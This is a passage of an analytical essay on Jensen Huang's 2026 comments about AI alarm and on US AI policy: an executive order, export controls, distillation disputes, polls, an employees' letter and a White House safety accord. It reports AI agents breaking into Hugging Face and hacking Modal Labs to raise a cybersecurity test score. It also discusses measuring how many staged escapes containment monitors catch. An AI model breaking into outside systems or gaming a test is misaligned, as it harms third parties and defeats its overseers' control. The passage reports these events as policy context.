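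A year without any reported escapes would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that containment was working or that monitors were missing escapes. The labs can tell the difference by staging escapes without telling the monitoring team and counting how many it catches. If the team catches 99 out of 100, a year without reports is good news, but if it catches only 60, four out of every ten real escapes could be going unnoticed. OpenAI already has its strongest models testing its containment all the time, so it should have much of the data needed to fill in the first two rows.

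## Federal policy and commercial interests

Huang addressed his July 2026 warning to officials who were deciding how closely to examine new frontier models before release and whether to restrict open-weight models from China. These decisions were mostly about hacking, theft and national rivalry, and did not depend on whether AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs.

### What Washington was deciding

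President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. He had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had invited top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same deadline to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

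Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The final order rules out any compulsory licence. The article says taking part may be close to compulsory anyway, since a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on security grounds.

The 60 days ended on 1 August, nine days after Axios published Huang's interview, so officials were still designing the process when he spoke.

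The administration had meanwhile used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, as a much blunter tool against Anthropic. In June the government applied them to Anthropic's latest models, and the company closed all public access to the models on 12 June, according to *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026). Access returned on 1 July. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the overall result a "de facto" licensing system, despite what the June order says about licences.

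The dispute over China was about distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing access to the stronger model's parameters. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi by distilling Anthropic's technology. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that distil on an "industrial scale". The Commerce Department told Axios that it was investigating possible export violations involving Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

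A government can punish distillation without banning open-weight models, but Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models as well. Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*, 2026). Huang shared the letter on 24 July and wrote that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Anthropic didn't sign, but its position on open models was closer to Nvidia's than their public quarrel suggests. It called for a crackdown on distillation but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI.

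### What Huang asked for

Huang wanted policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI over scenarios that hadn't happened. When Mike Allen asked whether he feared the administration could overcorrect, Huang said yes.

Wider consultation is hard to oppose, but Huang was himself an unusually well-connected chief executive. He told the Associated Press that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night". Adding him to the list would give Washington a third executive's view and still leave out nearly everyone else.

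Huang's other request permits more regulation than it seems to. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days before the interview appeared. Its agents had also hacked another company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Hacking by AI agents was therefore no longer a hypothetical harm, so the June order, which tests models for this kind of ability, meets Huang's standard.

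The export controls on Anthropic are a harder case. In June, Huang agreed that national security should come first, but said "you have to be very specific about the risk" before imposing such controls. That is a good standard, because once the risk is specified, the company knows what to fix and both sides can tell when the restriction should end.

By September, Huang was arguing that AI needed no new laws and that market forces could manage the risks, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). But in June he had told the Associated Press that some regulation and safety standards were necessary, and *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reported that he was not opposed to regulation. The most consistent reading is that he wanted officials to enforce existing law and the industry to adopt standards, with no new legislation.

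Trump's order tells prosecutors to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, but the main federal hacking statute generally covers only people who break in knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent escapes from a test by accident, its developer may have committed no crime under that statute, though the victim could still sue.

Huang argues for openness on the grounds that start-ups, universities and ordinary companies need models they can modify and run themselves. At the All-In Summit he said that 80% of AI start-ups use open models, according to Huxiu's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026). In Huxiu's summary of the Klein interview nine days later, the 80% refers instead to American start-ups using *Chinese* open models. The difference matters because a ban on Chinese models would barely affect start-ups that use American ones.

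American open models were somewhat weaker than Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an index of model intelligence, against 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A ban would have denied some start-ups a better model. Nvidia defended open models even though a ban would also have removed one of Nemotron's strongest competitors.

### Whether alarm does more harm than AI

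Huang told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He later told Klein that predictions of doom "are hurtful" because they could discourage young people from going to college (Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*). Dina reported that he also blamed alarm about AI for weakening local support for data centres.

At a December 2025 event, published as CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang said that "whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution", as the United States did with electricity. He said that about 80% of people in China think AI will do more good than harm, and that in America it is the other way round.

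In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

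But many of them use it. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. If Gallup and Reuters/Ipsos had surveyed the same people, at least a quarter of them would have to be both worried and using AI:

0.73 + 0.53 − 1 = 0.26

The two surveys covered different groups, since Gallup asked only employees, but fear and use clearly coexist.

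About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Computing firms probably use AI more because it is better at their kind of work. Fear is a poor explanation for the gap, because people in every industry hear the same warnings.

The figures also show use at work rising gradually. It might have risen faster without the warnings, but nobody can tell from national totals. Huang's claim that fear is holding back adoption is therefore plausible but untested. A proper test would compare similar companies whose staff had heard different amounts of alarm, or check whether use fell after a sudden burst of warnings, such as Coxon's posts in September.

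#### Data centres

In July 2026 the push for a moratorium on building data centres was "going mainstream" among House Democrats, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. The Straits Times attributes local opposition to electricity demand, utility bills and other effects on the neighbourhood. People can hold these objections and still believe that AI is safe. Huang accepts part of the problem, and told the Associated Press that the United States is "woefully behind in energy production".

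Spending on construction hasn't slowed. According to figures in Fortune, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 80% more than the total of about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this spending goes on data centres.

Spending is a lagging measure, however. Huang told the CSIS audience that an American data centre takes about three years from breaking ground to running an AI supercomputer. Much of the 2026 spending therefore went to projects companies had planned before the autumn's warnings. If towns refused permits out of fear in 2026, most of the resulting shortfall in capacity would appear around 2029.

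#### Students and careers

Huang's worry about students is reasonable in principle, because a false warning could keep someone out of a good career. He told Patel that doomers had warned people away from radiology and that the country is now short of radiologists. But hospitals were adding training places over that period, so fear among students is a poor explanation for the shortage.

Huang can't show that warnings about job losses hurt students without also showing that the warnings are wrong. Job prospects for young software developers have already been getting worse, so a student who heard the warnings and chose another field may have benefited.

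His larger comparison, between the harm from alarm and the harm from AI, has the same problem. Alarm can delay projects, reduce productivity and cause anxiety, but people can recover from all of these. The harm from AI depends on the probabilities in dispute. If the risk of catastrophe is zero, almost any harm from alarm is larger, but if it is 1%, alarm that leads to better safeguards could easily do more good than harm.

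Some of the alarm about AI has led to safeguards. OpenAI tightened its containment after its agents' break-ins, and the White House persuaded six companies to promise outside audits while the public was demanding action. Huang supports both measures but omits them when he describes the effects of alarm.

### Commercial interests on both sides

The simplest criticism of Huang is that he was trying to sell chips. Nvidia can sell more of them if AI grows and governments restrict it less, as Axios noted in September. On 6 September he announced on X that artificial general intelligence had arrived, credited OpenAI's latest model and promised 400,000 more chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026)).

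Huang told Klein that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to build and rents for $40 billion to $50 billion a year, according to 董静. At that rent, each month of delay costs the owner $3.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Customers who expect long delays will order fewer chips.

Export rules matter to Nvidia even more directly. At CSIS, Huang called China the second-largest technology market in the world and said that nothing could replace it. He also made a public-interest argument for selling there. He said that China's chip industry was doubling every year without Nvidia, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20% to 30%. Suppose China's industry starts at a tenth of its rivals' size and they grow by 25% a year. It gains on them by a factor of 1.6 each year (2 ÷ 1.25), so it catches up in about five years:

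1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5

That calculation assumes that China can keep doubling, which gets harder as an industry grows. It is also the wrong measure for anyone who wants to slow Chinese AI over the next two years, because selling Nvidia's chips to China would immediately give its AI developers more computing power, even if it slowed the growth of China's chip industry.

Open models serve Nvidia's interests less obviously. According to Patel, five large cloud companies provide about 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and Anthropic and Google mostly run their models on their own or other companies' chips rather than Nvidia's. If a few closed labs win the market, Nvidia will have a small number of powerful customers who can take their business elsewhere. Thousands of companies running open models would depend on it much more. This is an inference from Nvidia's position, and Huang gives other reasons for supporting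 openness.

#### The labs' interests

Huang alleges that some of the labs want Washington to write "regulations to their advantage". Economists call it regulatory capture when rules are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

Regulation can favor large labs through fixed costs. Suppose a new law requires every developer to spend $50 million a year on safety tests. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.25% of its revenue. A start-up with $100 million would pay half, and would probably give up. The big lab might welcome that law even if the tests were useless. Restrictions on open-weight models would also help the closed labs by removing a cheap alternative to their products.

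Smaller developers have reason to be suspicious of joint safety standards. The Canadian AI company Cohere objected when Anthropic called for labs to set them in September, Ingham reported. AI companies also spend money on politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times.

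Huang's suggestion that fear sells security products is believable for warnings about hacking, because a company that issues them can also sell protection. It explains warnings about extinction much less well, since Hinton has no security product to sell and Coxon gave up his job.

The lab employees who called for tools to slow AI down also had a lot to lose. Guggenheim described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires, and much of that wealth is presumably in shares whose value depends on rapid growth. Anthropic's experience in June doesn't look like successful regulatory capture either, since the company had urged Washington to take the risks of advanced AI seriously and then lost its best products for 19 days.

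### What a motive can show

Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that "you can't ignore that he's talking his own book", but also called Huang "genuinely a techno-optimist". Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he spent more time acknowledging people's fears and explaining why they should worry less. Huang did more of that with Klein two weeks later.

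Huang's criticism of the AI labs that buy Nvidia's chips is compatible with self-interest, because Nvidia would lose far more if those labs persuaded governments to slow AI down than if they were annoyed with him. His defenders often point out that a salesman would normally avoid criticising customers, which has some merit, especially as the labs can buy chips elsewhere. Nvidia also invests in some of its customers. "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in," Huang told investors in September.

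A motive affects how much we learn from hearing someone make a claim. Suppose you think it equally likely that AI is safe or dangerous, and three people tell you that it is safe:

| Speaker | Chance of saying so if AI is safe | Chance of saying so if it is dangerous | Your confidence that AI is safe, after hearing this speaker alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains if you believe it | 95% | 90% | 51% |
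| Has no stake | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Loses if you believe it | 50% | 5% | 91% |

Someone who sells AI chips would say nearly the same thing whether or not AI was dangerous, so his reassurance is almost no evidence that it is safe. But a motive can make testimony worthless without making it evidence for the opposite, so it is a mistake to conclude that AI is dangerous because a chip seller called it safe, or that it is safe because AI labs profit from fear.

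This is a reason to pay more attention to what each side says against its own interest. Huang's concessions that call centres will be highly automated and that an AI investment bubble will come someday are more informative than his assurance that doom is nonsense. Amodei's warnings that his own products may cause lasting job loss deserve some extra weight for the same reason, but less than they otherwise would because new rules might help Anthropic.

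Evidence that anybody can check, such as the payroll records and the break-in at Hugging Face, also means the same thing whatever the motives of the person citing it.

Huang may also have a commercial interest in safety. The tenfold growth in evaluation he predicts would require many chips, and OpenAI already uses about a fifth of its computing power for monitoring. Nvidia can make money whether AI is developed carefully or carelessly, as long as development continues.

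### The employees' letter

On 28 July, five days after the interview appeared, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is different from asking for an immediate slowdown.

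News reports give different numbers of signatures because people kept signing. Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July, and Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August. The "more than 1,300" that Klein put to Huang in September is therefore right. On the first evening, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the results:

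| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Employees | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees didn't sign, and we can't tell from the letter what they think. Some will have disagreed, and others may not have wanted to attach their names to it. But the signers included senior executives and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so support for the letter wasn't limited to junior staff.

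Verification tools matter because a lab that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have done the same. If inspectors could check how much computing power each lab was using to train new models, a lab could agree to slow down only for as long as the others did. Axios reported in July that Sam Altman had already accepted that OpenAI might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

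### From "hoax" to an accord

Federal policy changed quickly in September, though less than the headlines suggested. On 9 September a group of policy advocates told Trump that the voluntary framework agencies had designed under the June order "must be public" (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

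On 14 September, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". According to Hong, he also rejected calls for more regulation that day, arguing that existing criminal and civil law was enough. Huang was making the same argument that month.

Fifteen days later Trump signed a safety accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems do what their designers intended, and to try to stop their models from hacking into other systems. Huang attended, and Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution".

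The accord originally had no deadlines, and nobody could enforce it. The White House task force in charge of it formally adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and set deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

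Amodei proposed much stricter measures in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Laws would require frontier labs to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called this plan "regulatory capture". The charge is more plausible for compulsory testing, which could burden a new competitor more than Anthropic, than for the waiting period. The waiting period would mainly hold back whichever labs had the strongest models and give their rivals months to catch up, so a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for it.

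### Auditors, and how much Huang influenced

Huang's clearest match with federal policy is on outside auditors. At the All-In Summit on 14 September he suggested third-party evaluation modelled on financial audits, Huxiu reported, and the companies promised independent auditors two weeks later. The accord is a good deal weaker than the model he chose:

| | Audit of a listed American company | White House accord | Amodei's November plan |
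| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal requirement | Yes | No | Yes, for frontier labs |
| Timing | Every year | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Who can act on a bad result | Investors, regulators and courts | Mainly the company and its board | The government, by blocking risky training |

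*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports no completion date for the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then receive no findings for a year.

Financial auditing also shows the risk of letting a company choose its own auditor. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors, but there is no equivalent board for AI auditors. The government's own testing centre might help, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

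None of the reporting on the accord traces the idea of outside auditors to Huang. He had suggested it in public, and he had the president's ear, as Donevan, Ermyas and Summers (2026) put it in *Understanding Jensen Huang's AI optimism and how it influences President Trump*. But Amodei and the lab employees also wanted outside evaluators, and the administration was under pressure from the public and from the break-ins.

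His influence also had obvious limits. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models without the clarity he wanted, and officials threatened Chinese developers the same week he defended open models. The best-documented connection is on chip exports, but even there Axios wrote only that his relationship with Trump had "coincided with" Nvidia's policy wins, not that he had caused them.

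Nvidia's signature commits the company, whoever runs it, to hiring an auditor for its own models. Huang resigned three weeks before the task force set the deadline. National Review's podcast episode *Jensen Huang is Back* (23 November 2026) described a "shocking return" to the job.
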